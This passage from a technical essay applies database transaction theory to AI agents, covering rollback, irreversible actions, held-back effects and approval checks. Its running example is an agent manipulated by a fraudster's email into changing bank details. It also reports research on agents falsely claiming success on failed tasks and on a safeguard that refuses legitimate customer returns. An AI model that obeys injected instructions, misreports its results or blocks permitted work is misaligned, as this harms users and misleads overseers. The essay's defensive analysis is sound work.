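A manipulated agent violates both this assumption and the fail-fast one. Everything Agent A knows about the supplier's new account comes from the criminal's email. If it checks its work against that email, everything matches, so it has no reason to stop. Isolating it from other transactions doesn't help, because the error was in its instructions. An honest mistake can have the same result: if an agent misreads an account number early in a task and then relies on its own notes, its later checks won't catch the mistake.

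No locking rule can make a transaction correct. An independent check can partly compensate if it uses evidence from another source, such as a call to the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

### Where the model still applies

A strong reply to these objections is that the proof that strict schedules make aborts clean doesn't assume the aborted transaction was correct, so it applies to fraud as well as to crashes. It also doesn't matter who discovers the error, so a separate check can abort an agent's task if the agent fails to stop itself. Errors are harder to detect when an agent is wrong and keeps going, but aborting its task is just as effective.

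The database guarantee therefore still holds inside any boundary where the system handles every operation, hides unfinished work from outsiders, and can delay the commit until a check is complete.

*VST* (2026) describes a system that meets these conditions, in which agents search for signals that predict investment returns. It runs one trial transaction at a time and keeps all the results in a separate area until they commit. To roll back, it deletes that area and resumes from the last committed state, keeping only an audit record. The rollback is exact, but the setting is unusually easy because nothing else runs at the same time and the work consists of reports and data rather than payments or emails.

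Cordon applies the same idea to a wider range of work by checking the whole task before it commits. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 risky tasks, and it stopped all of them before they committed. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, caught five only after the commit and missed the other 26. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would catch unforeseen errors. The test does show that checking the whole task can catch problems that narrower checks miss.

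The result then depends on how good the check is. Atomix can run a check just before the commit, but the user has to supply it. Another language model could review the agent's work, but Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that such reviewers did poorly on simulated customer-service tasks. The agents claimed success on 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks they failed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model reviewer scored no more than 0.65 at telling these false claims from real successes, and confident closing messages tended to fool the reviewers.

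False claims were much rarer in telecom tasks (3% of failures), where a simulated customer could independently verify the result. Advani cautions that one such setting cannot prove that verification caused the difference, but the finding suggests that a check should examine what actually changed instead of relying on the agent's account.

In the supplier example, the company could make Agent A's commit wait for a phone call to the supplier, and hold the payment and the email until then. Agent B would still be waiting to read the bank details. If the call exposed the fraud, a single abort would restore the old details and cancel the payment and the email. If the payment had already gone to the bank, the abort would restore the details but not bring back the money.

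## Which actions cannot be undone?

A payment that has reached another company's bank is one of many effects that an abort cannot remove. In 1981, Gray sorted actions into three classes. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing. A protected action, such as an ordinary database update, can be undone and must be undone if the transaction aborts. A real action cannot be undone. Gray put operating cash dispensers and airplane wings in this class, along with committing a transaction.

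Gray used a Greek myth to explain the difference between actions that can be undone and those that cannot. Theseus unrolled a ball of string as he walked into the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur, and followed the string back out. The string was a log that let him undo his entry, but leaving did not undo the Minotaur's death because the Minotaur was not a protected object.

Gray's IBM colleague Lindsay noted in *Jim Gray at IBM* that people can compensate for a real action. After firing a missile, they could "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Gray gave two more examples in *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an interview in Dr. Dobb's magazine: drilling a hole in metal and handing someone a dollar bill. He could ask for the dollar back, but that would be another action.

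An agent's tools are hard to sort this way because the same tool call can belong to different categories. Deleting a file, for example, is a protected action if the system has kept a copy and a real action if no copy exists.

### A test for an inverse

Weikum and Vossen give a definition that helps with such cases. Take an operation f, and let α be any sequence of operations before it and ω any sequence after it. Then f⁻¹ is the inverse of f if the operations in α and ω return the same results in both of these sequences:

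α f f⁻¹ ω

α ω

In other words, nobody who uses the system afterwards can tell that f and f⁻¹ ever happened.

The test compares answers, so an inverse doesn't have to restore the old data. For example, a bank can undo a deposit by subtracting its amount from the current balance. Restoring the old balance would also erase any later deposits.

The definition applies to "a given interface", meaning a fixed set of operations. Removing a deposit cancels it exactly if customers can only ask for their balance, but not if they can also print a statement, because the statement shows two entries. Somebody therefore has to choose which later operations count before applying the test.

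Restoring a file from a saved copy passes if the later operations read only the file's contents, but not if one of them reads its last-modified time.

Refunding a card charge restores the customer's balance but not the statement, which still shows both transactions. The definition also assumes that the refund comes straight after the charge, but in practice the bank may decline another purchase before the refund arrives.

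Recalling an email can undo sending it if nobody has read the message and the mail system deletes it. Once somebody has read it, a recall can't undo the sending, because that person can still be asked what the message said.

Revoking a leaked password limits the damage but does not undo the leak. A true inverse would make the password secret again, so that only its owner knew it and could still use it. Revocation stops the password from working for anyone, including the owner, and an intruder keeps anything already copied from the account.

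### The objection that time always passes

A sceptic could argue that no action can be completely undone, because even after a perfect restoration, time has passed and the computer has used some electricity.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, treats time and computation as sunk costs and leaves them out of the state that a rollback has to restore. Under Weikum and Vossen's test, too, lost time counts only if it changes the answer a later operation returns. In robotics, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the robot can get from it back to its task's normal starting states.

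This reply seems right, because a definition that counts every action as irreversible can't help anyone choose between two actions. But accepting it means somebody has to decide which differences matter, and sometimes the delay matters most. If an agent takes a shop's website offline for four hours and then restores every file, the files pass the test, but the shop has lost four hours of orders.

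### What reversibility depends on

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

1. Somebody has recorded the old state in full.
2. Whoever is undoing the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the first requirement without meeting either of the others.

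The second requirement depends on who controls the backup. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that saves a file's old contents before its file tools write to the file, so it can undo the edit by itself. If the only backup belongs to a hosting company, recovery depends on that company's cooperation.

The third requirement rules out more actions than it seems to. *L3M* classes both pushing code to a shared repository and fetching a web page as actions that the harness cannot undo. Even fetching a page just to read it sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can contain private data.

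A reversible action can become irreversible over time, even if the agent does nothing more. A provider deletes old backups when its retention period ends, and a card company stops accepting disputes after a deadline. To be rolled back, an action must still be reversible when somebody discovers the error. If errors usually take a week to discover, a backup that lasts a day is of little use.

Zhai and colleagues also count an action as irreversible when compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, imagine an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is over budget, so the agent cancels. This undoes the hotel booking, but the flight is non-refundable. The same tool call would have been recoverable with a refundable fare.

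### Five kinds of permanent effect

People call all sorts of effects irreversible, but the reasons differ, and so do the precautions that help.

Disclosure is permanent because deleting a message or restoring a backup does not make readers forget what they read. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

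Destroying data is permanent only if nobody has a copy, so a backup made beforehand can make it fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that updates a database and commits before it returns. A later rollback command did nothing because no transaction was open. But when they had saved the old values first, they could write them back.

After a payment settles, the money still exists, but somebody else controls it. In the supplier example, that person is a criminal who won't send it back.

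Whether a physical act is permanent depends on what the machine can reach and repair. Shaik and Venkataraman's examples include an object that falls off a table, a burnt-out motor, and a box that a robot tapes shut before packing it. In one of their simulations, a robot arm practised moving objects around a table with nobody to reset the scene. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf just below the edge, the arm still knocked objects off just as often, but no run ended with an object out of reach.

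An operator can't undo other people's reactions to an agent's actions because the operator doesn't control those people. Trofimov and Novikov describe a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it. They call this "phantom compensation" because the withdrawal succeeds but the supplier's action still stands. The operator can prevent such reactions only by controlling when outsiders see the effects of the agent's actions.

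One tool call can have several of these effects. For example, Agent A's confirmation email discloses information and invites a reaction from the supplier.

### Twelve common actions

The table lists twelve actions and the closest thing to an inverse for each. It gives time limits as events rather than numbers of days because providers set their own deadlines. Git, which appears in two rows, is a system that records successive versions of a project's files.

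| Action | Nearest inverse | Time limit | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Write back a saved copy | Until the copy expires or someone else edits the file | Nothing in the contents |
| Delete a file | Restore it from the trash or a backup | Until the provider deletes the copy | The loss of any changes since the last backup |
| Commit a change in a local Git repository | Move the branch back one step | Until someone commits on top of it | Usually nothing, but undoing a merge can lose its unfinished state |
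| Push code to a shared repository | Push a corrected version | Until someone copies the code | Other people's copies, including any secrets in them |
| Update a database row | Write back the saved value | Until someone else changes the row | Decisions that people made using the wrong value |
| Close a browser tab with unsaved text | Reopen the tab | Until the browser restarts | The loss of the text in some browsers and editors |
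| Send an email | Recall it | Until someone reads it | What the reader knows and does |
| Charge a card | Refund it | Until the refund deadline | Two statement entries and possibly a fee |
| Send a bank transfer | Ask the banks to freeze and return it | Until the recipient moves the money | Whatever the banks cannot recover |
| Cancel a flight booking | Book again | While seats remain | A new booking number and any difference in fare |
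| Expose a password | Revoke it | Until someone uses it | Any data that an intruder has copied |
| Drill a hole in a part | Replace the part | None | The scrapped part and its cost |

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show why an action's inverse often stops being valid once someone else starts working. They had an agent's tool edit a file and then tried to undo the edit. If nobody had touched the file since, restoring the copy saved before the edit worked every time. If someone had edited a different paragraph, restoring that copy erased their work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge program changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

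The same thing happened in a database. Dropping a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also erased a row another user had added. A strict schedule prevents this only until the commit. After that, whoever undoes the action has to check for later work that the undo would erase.

You can't always tell from an action's name whether it can be undone. In the browser tests, reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a rich-text editor.

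### How systems classify actions

To treat irreversible actions differently, a system has to identify them before they run. The simplest way is to have the tool's publisher label them. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets publishers mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

These labels currently provide little information. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools. The destructive label is meaningful only for tools that can change things, and only 12.9% of the tools could do so and had the label set to yes or no. Publishers had marked just 3.1% as destructive. Many programs also ignore the label. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 programs and toolkits for running agents. By default, 39 of them handled an ordinary call the same way whether or not the tool was labeled destructive.

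Experts can also rate the tools. Waghmare and Sufi, with AI assistance, drafted a registry that sorts 536 tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They rated 21.5% of the tools irreversible, compared with the 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of tools and the second is a share of calls, and agents may use the riskier tools much less often.

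Their rules can also consider a call's arguments and the agent's earlier actions. For example, once an agent has read data, the system treats any call that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to recorded attacks on agents. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, while a simpler rule that only separated reads from writes flagged it in 18. The first rule caught the other 11 because it treated a web fetch as a possible leak.

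Raters don't agree well on the finer classes. Sufi reviewed 150 of the registry's ratings with AI help and settled on a class for 148. Of these, 75 matched the registry, and most of the others were stricter than the registry's ratings. The registry had called 31 of the tools restorable, and Sufi kept that rating for one of them. The disagreements were often about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it, which are the second and third requirements for exact restoration.

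A yes-or-no question is easier. When Yao and colleagues had two language models judge whether tools were destructive, the models agreed on 89% of them. Human annotators checked a sample of the labels, and whenever they disagreed with the models, the models had been stricter. Strict ratings cause unnecessary approval requests, but lenient ones can let real effects through, as happened with the deliberately misclassified emails in the Atomix trials.

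Machine-learning researchers had earlier tried to learn reversibility from experience. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes precedence, a 2021 measure that estimates how consistently one state follows another in recorded behaviour. A score near 0.5 means either order is equally common, while a score near 1 means the order is almost always the same, so the change is probably irreversible. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that judging reversibility by the direction of time can't distinguish being stuck from resting harmlessly, because an object lying out of reach on the floor looks the same from one moment to the next.

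### POLAR

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person write down how each tool's effects can be reversed. The result is an ontology, a formal description of the things in some domain and the relations between them. It uses five relations, each with its own score:

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
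| Another tool reverses the action at a cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect on an outside party | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1, and the loss is a number below 1 that stands for something like a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.855.

Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. It checks conditions against the current records and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step:

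φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the sequence π

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. It doesn't run the reversal or simulate the full result of the call, so a high score doesn't prove that recovery would work. The score also doesn't measure how much harm the action could do. A harmless thank-you email scores 0, while an expensive mistake can score 1 if the ontology lists an exact inverse.

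Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They ran six models with no safeguard, with POLAR, and with adapted versions of two other safeguards. Each combination attempted 50 tasks three times, and the benchmark scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

POLAR raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. It helped most on airline tasks, where four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.351 to 0.462. The two strongest models scored lower with POLAR, and one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.660 to 0.541. On shop tasks, five of the six models scored lower, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

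Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. The airline ontology contains no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked almost every change when the researchers made it accept only exact inverses. Qwen3-8B still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system in the same tests. Weak models probably attempt many wrong changes, so almost any safeguard that blocks changes could help them.

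In the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because it classed them as effects on outside parties. Customers often have good reason to request these, and an agent that refuses fails the task.

The scores measure only whether the agent completed its task, so they can't show whether POLAR prevented harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, similarly criticizes several agent benchmarks for counting a payment or deletion as correct if it satisfies the task, even if nobody could later trace and repair it.

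POLAR also has a mode that asks the user to confirm a call instead of refusing it. This mode could suit returns and exchanges better, but Kang and colleagues withheld its comparative results because their records conflicted.

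## Can irreversible actions be held back until the work is checked?

POLAR refuses an action that it cannot reverse, which can mean refusing something the customer wanted. A less drastic option is to accept the action but hold it back until the whole task commits. An action delayed this way is called a gated effect. For example, when the agent asks to send an email, the system stores it and sends it only when the task commits. If the task aborts first, the system deletes the email and nobody has to undo anything.

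### Deferred output and output commit

Databases already do this with what a transaction shows on a screen, a method that *The Problem* calls deferred output.

Output was a harder problem for designers of systems that survive crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes systems of many programs that send each other messages. Each program regularly saves its state and restarts from a saved copy after a crash. The programs can all roll back together, but rolling back can't erase a character that has already been printed. The survey therefore treats the outside world as a special program that never crashes, never rolls back and takes no part in recovery.

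Suppose a program tells a cash machine to pay out and then crashes. If its last saved copy is older than the payment, it restarts with no record of having paid. To prevent this, the system must make sure, before it sends any message to the outside world, that it can recover the state from which it sends that message, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output commit problem.

How long the output has to wait depends on how the system saves its state. If the programs save their states jointly, they have to finish a new joint save before releasing any output. If each program logs every incoming message before acting on it, it can release output on its own, because it can replay the log to return to the same state. By 2002, according to Elnozahy and colleagues, this had become the main argument for keeping such logs.

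Output commit deals only with crashes. The survey leaves out components that keep running after they go wrong, as agents often do. If the company had followed this rule, its system would have kept a record of paying the invoice even after a crash, but it would still have paid the criminal. A system that holds an agent's actions must therefore also wait until somebody has checked the work before releasing them. That check can take hours, much longer than saving a record.

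### How Atomix holds and releases actions

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues that wraps tool calls in transactions, separates running a tool from making its effects final. A transaction goes through four steps:

1. **Execute.** The adapter for each tool records what the call reads and what it may change. Reversible effects, such as database updates and refundable bookings, happen immediately. Bufferable effects, such as changes to data in memory, wait in a private area. Irreversible effects, such as emails and bank transfers, wait at the adapter, and the agent receives a made-up reply saying that the call is queued.
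2. **Seal.** Once every call has returned, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) declares the transaction complete. If a late call tries to add something, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Check.** Atomix waits until all earlier transactions that touched the same resources have ended. If anything this transaction read has changed in the meantime, Atomix aborts it and tries again. It also runs any extra check that the user has supplied.
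4. **Commit or abort.** On a commit, Atomix carries out the waiting effects and accepts the reversible ones as final. On an abort, it discards whatever is still waiting and compensates for the reversible effects, starting with the latest.

The waiting rule in step 3 uses logical timestamps, which are numbers that put the work in order. A transaction T can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T), for every resource r that T read or may change

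Here e(T) is the latest timestamp in T. Each resource has a frontier, a number that the orchestrator may raise to e only when every transaction on that resource with a timestamp below e has ended.

Suppose transactions 4 and 7 both use the supplier's record. While transaction 4 is open, the record's frontier cannot pass 4, so transaction 7 must wait and its emails stay in the queue. When transaction 4 ends, the orchestrator can raise the frontier to 7. If transaction 4 changed the record after transaction 7 had read it, transaction 7 aborts and restarts.

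This resembles the rule for recoverable schedules, but it also protects people outside the system, who don't receive the email until the earlier work has ended.

The rule works only if the orchestrator raises the frontier at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues made it raise the frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order. When they prevented it from ever raising the frontier, all 200 waited indefinitely.

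### How well Atomix recovers from failed calls

The first test measured how well agents finish their work when tool calls go wrong. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 simulated customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ-bench and made each call go wrong with a set probability. Some calls failed before taking effect, some took effect but returned an error, and some ran twice. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving stray or duplicate effects.

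Atomix was compared with seven alternatives. One of them, checkpoint replay, restores a saved state after a fault and reruns the work from there.

| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% fault rate (30 tasks) | 30% fault rate (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

At the 30% fault rate, Atomix succeeded on 17 tasks and checkpoint replay on 16. In a larger run of 114 trials at the 10% rate, Atomix succeeded in 67 and checkpoint replay in 61, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So there is little evidence that Atomix finishes more tasks than checkpoint replay.

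Atomix did much better than the other six methods, but the size of its lead depends on the test. When the researchers made faults arrive in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded on 67% of tasks and an agent with no transactions succeeded on 60%. On website tasks with a 30% fault rate, Atomix scored 57% and the best of the other six scored 48%. The researchers wrote all the competing methods themselves, as simplified versions inside one test program. They describe the fault rates as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often real tools fail.

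### How well Atomix holds back emails

In the email test, every task aborted and its email was never supposed to go out, so the test measured damage rather than finished work. It covered five causes of abort, with 100 trials each: a failed tool, a timeout, a change in data that the agent had read, a veto by the final check, and a decision to follow a different plan.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
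|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two other methods set up to hold the email | 0 each |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the email misclassified | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails in a matching set of trials, so Atomix did not prevent leaks simply by blocking every email. Seeing no leaks in 500 trials is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 0.7%.

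Checkpoint replay, which had tied with Atomix on finished tasks, did badly here because rerunning the work can resend the email. Compensation did even worse because no later action can unsend an email.

Three different designs scored zero, which suggests that holding the email matters more than how Atomix does it. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix's advantage is convenience. It needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with roughly 30 and 50 for the other two.

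These trials did not test whether a system can detect that a task has gone wrong, because the researchers chose in advance which tasks would abort. In a separate test, Atomix by itself committed all 22 transactions with invalid content, but committed none after the researchers added a check for that content. Atomix can therefore hold Agent A's payment reliably, but something else has to detect that the payment is fraudulent. Atomix is also a prototype that runs as a single program, and the researchers do not claim that it would prevent duplicates after a crash in a system spread over several machines.

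### Cordon's rule for committing

Atomix leaves the final check to its users, whereas Cordon has a rule for what the check must cover. Chen and colleagues write the limits on a task at time t as

C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)

where I_t is what the user currently wants, A_t is what the agent has authority to do, and P_t is the system's policy. A task T may commit only if

valid(T, C_t) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D)

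The task as a whole must satisfy the current limits, all its external effects E must still be on hold, and the system must still be able to undo the task's writes W and deletions D.

The limits apply at a specific time because they can change while the agent works. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software deployment under a single approval, which somebody then revokes. If the system checked the approval only at the start, the deployment would go ahead without authority. The paper proposes requiring at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect at the moment it commits. If one approval has lapsed, the action can still proceed if another valid approval covers the same effect.

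Cordon judges the task as a whole by recording which results the agent used to produce each later result or action, then applying nine rules. One rule stops anything derived from a secret from reaching an unauthorized recipient, even if the agent has replaced the original text with a summary. Another stops untrusted input from justifying a sensitive change unless the current limits allow it.

That second rule fits the supplier fraud well, since Agent A changed the bank details because of an outside email. If the company had marked incoming email as untrusted and bank details as sensitive, a system with this rule could have stopped the change before it committed. It would also have stopped a supplier's legitimate change of bank, so a person would still have to tell the two apart.

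Cordon keeps outgoing actions in what Chen and colleagues call an effect outbox. Each entry lists the destination, the content, the results it came from, its approval status and a unique key that helps prevent the system from sending it twice. After a crash, actions that were still waiting stay in the outbox. Cordon resends an action it had already started sending only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

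### What Cordon costs

Cordon stopped all 45 tasks in its main test, but every task was risky, so the test could not measure false alarms. Chen and colleagues looked for these by running ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks. On the τ-bench tasks, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, which involve working at a command line, it scored 100% both ways. These results are encouraging, although ordinary benchmark tasks may seldom involve the secrets and untrusted inputs that Cordon's rules cover.

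The delays were modest. The risky tasks averaged 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and always got it. When it rejected risky actions instead, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because some tasks ended early. A busy manager would probably take longer to answer than the approvers in this test.

Holding changes back also made aborts quick. In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed when the mistake had changed a file's permissions.

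### When the facts change during the wait

While an agent's requested action is held, other people and programs keep making changes, so the system has to decide which changes should cancel the action. If it ignores them all, it may release an action that no longer makes sense, but if it cancels after every change, it may never release anything.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of check on a real database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting someone access. A global check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A version check blocks it if the record it concerns has changed. A predicate check looks again at the specific facts that make the action safe, such as whether a manager's approval still stands.

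The global, version and predicate checks all blocked the action for every dangerous change that the researchers had planned for. Across 1,600 harmless changes, such as a new entry in an audit field, the global check blocked the action every time, the version check blocked it 80% of the time and the predicate check never blocked it.

However, the predicate check can catch only the dangers covered by its list of facts. The researchers also tested five dangers not on the list, such as another job starting to use a file just before its deletion. The predicate check let the action through in all 20 trials of each. The version check caught three of the five because those dangers happened to change the record. It missed the newly used file because the system recorded the file's use in a different table.

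Atomix checks for changed data by comparing versions, so it probably aborts some tasks because of harmless changes. This matters more the longer actions are held, since more of what the agent read will have changed by the end. It also matters more for an agent than for an ordinary program, because rerunning the task takes time and may lead to a different result.

The final check should happen in the same step as the write, because an earlier check misses any change made between the two. When Zheng and colleagues checked before writing and deliberately made changes in that gap, 45.5% of all operations were unsafe, the same share as with no check at all. When they left the timing to chance, at most 0.2% were unsafe, because the gap is small.

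Permissions are harder to check in this way because they are often stored in a separate system. When the researchers withdrew permission just after that system had approved the action, the action still went ahead.

The system should also track what the agent saw. In one version of the test, the agent had to state the version number of the record it had read. Small language models sometimes gave the wrong number, and when that number happened to match the record's new version, the check passed. This let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases, compared with none when the system stored the number itself.

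The message an agent gets after the system blocks an action affects what it tries next. Agents retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time when the message included only the fact that the version had changed and they then saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried it 1.6% of the time when the message included the failed condition and the current value. These agents were small models, so stronger ones may need less help.

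### When the check is wrong

One safeguard is to have a person approve each action, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the programming agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue. A classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

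The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a catch rate of 13.6% is low enough that a tired person's approval should be treated as a weak check.

Users behave differently when Claude shows them a plan for the whole task, and reject 39% of those plans. They may want something different rather than have spotted a danger, but they do seem to read the plans. This is one reason to hold actions until the end of a task, when the system can ask one question about everything it is about to release instead of dozens along the way.

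The classifier's 89% may not carry over to the supplier fraud either, because the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous and Agent A's payment looks like any other. Catching the fraud still takes independent evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

### When the agent needs a real reply

According to *The Problem*, deferring output works well if a transaction collects all its input before it produces any output. A transaction can't defer a question if it needs the answer to continue.

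Agents often need a response to the action being held back. If Agent A emails the supplier to ask which invoice is overdue and the email is held, a placeholder reply of "queued" doesn't give it the answer. The agent may also misread the placeholder and tell a customer that an email has been sent when it is still waiting.

Atomix avoids part of this problem because its reversible actions return real results, such as a hotel confirmation number, which the agent can use later in the task. The problem remains when the agent needs the result of an action it can't undo.

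When an agent must send a question and wait for the answer, the operator can split the task into two transactions. The first sends the question and commits, and the second begins when the answer arrives. Each can still abort cleanly, but aborting the second does not unsend the question. The operator should therefore check the question before it is sent, when the agent has done only half the work.

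Sending the question before the commit creates a different problem. *The Problem* warns that if the task then aborts and runs again, the database cannot reuse the user's first answer, because the second run may find different data and ask something else. Suppose an agent asks a manager to approve a $12,000 payment, gets a yes and then aborts. By the second attempt, the invoice has risen to $15,000. The manager never agreed to the higher amount, so the agent has to ask again.

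### When two held actions belong together

Agent A has two irreversible actions waiting, the payment and the email that confirms it. The company wants either both to happen or neither, but the bank and the email service are separate businesses, and the company can only send the requests one after the other. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the task is half done.

Databases solve this with two-phase commit. Each participant first guarantees that it can complete its part, and a coordinator signals them to proceed only after all have done so. Every participant must support the first step, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and email servers don't. They conclude that no software layered above the tools can fix this.

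Atomix releases the actions in order, retries a failed action a limited number of times and then stops. It records which actions went out and which did not, so that a person can sort out the rest. The operator can reduce the harm from a failure by choosing the order. For example, paying a supplier before sending the email that confirms the payment is safer, because somebody can send the email later if it fails. If the email goes first and the bank refuses the payment, the company has told its supplier something false.

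### How long to hold an action

A longer hold gives more time to find errors, but it also delays all the actions that were fine. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how to balance the two.

Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, and releasing a wrong action costs L. Each hour of delay costs k. If the action is wrong, the time until somebody notices follows an exponential distribution with mean t, which means that an error nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light in any given hour. After a hold of h hours, the chance that an error is still hidden is e^(−h/t). The expected cost of the hold is then

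C(h) = pL·e^(−h/t) + kh

The first term is the expected loss from errors that nobody catches in time, and the second is the cost of waiting. The total is lowest when one more minute of waiting costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(pL/t)·e^(−h/t) = k

and therefore

h = t·ln(pL/(kt))

If the error rate p is 1%, the loss L is $10,000, the delay cost k is $5 an hour and the mean detection delay t is 2 hours, then pL is $100 and kt is $10. The best hold is therefore 2 × ln(10), or about 4.6 hours.

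| Hold | Expected loss from errors | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 1 hour | $61 | $5 | $66 |
| 4.6 hours | $10 | $23 | $33 |
| 12 hours | under $1 | $60 | $60 |
| 24 hours | under $1 | $120 | $120 |

The best hold catches 90% of the errors and cuts the expected cost by two-thirds. Holding every action for a full day would cost more than not holding them at all.

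The company should not hold the action if pL is no larger than kt. That happens here if the agent becomes ten times more reliable, because pL falls to $10, or if errors take an average of 20 hours to notice, because kt rises to $100. Slower detection therefore justifies a longer hold only up to a point, after which waiting costs more than it saves.

For a larger loss, such as the average of about $123,000 reported for business email compromise, the same formula gives a hold of about 56 hours if detection takes 24 hours on average.

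The calculation assumes that an error can be found while the action is still on hold, but some errors are found only because the action was released. If the company would learn about the fraud only when the real supplier complained about a missing payment, holding the payment for 4.6 hours would just delay the complaint by 4.6 hours.

If only a share s of errors can be discovered during the hold, the formula becomes t·ln(spL/(kt)). With the original numbers, the best hold is about 3.2 hours when half of the errors can be discovered in that time, and zero when only a tenth can. Phoning the supplier raises s, because the call can expose the fraud while the payment is still in the queue.

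## What does isolation cost when several agents work at once?

Under a strict schedule, no other transaction can read or overwrite the new bank details until Agent A's task ends. If the company phones the supplier before it lets the task commit, Agent B and anyone else who needs that record have to wait as well.

This is usually acceptable in databases because their transactions are short. According to Gray, the largest airlines and banks in 1981 had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 transactions running at any instant, and each lasted a second or two. An agent's task lasts longer, mainly because of the time the model takes between tool calls. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a tool call typically finishes in milliseconds, while the model needs seconds or minutes to produce the next one.

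Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous October. A task that needs a manager's approval also can't finish until the manager answers.

Suppose eight agents must each change the same record, and each takes a write lock on it at the start of a 20-minute task. The first agent starts immediately, the second waits 20 minutes, and the eighth waits 7 × 20 = 140 minutes. The average wait is 70 minutes. If the tasks took 20 milliseconds each, the eighth would wait only 140 milliseconds.

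Taking the lock later would shorten the wait. If each agent locked the record only for the last two minutes of its task, the eighth would wait at most 14 minutes. But an agent usually has to read a record before it can decide how to change it. If two agents keep read locks on the record while they decide, neither can get a write lock, because each is waiting for the other to release its read lock.

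### Deadlock

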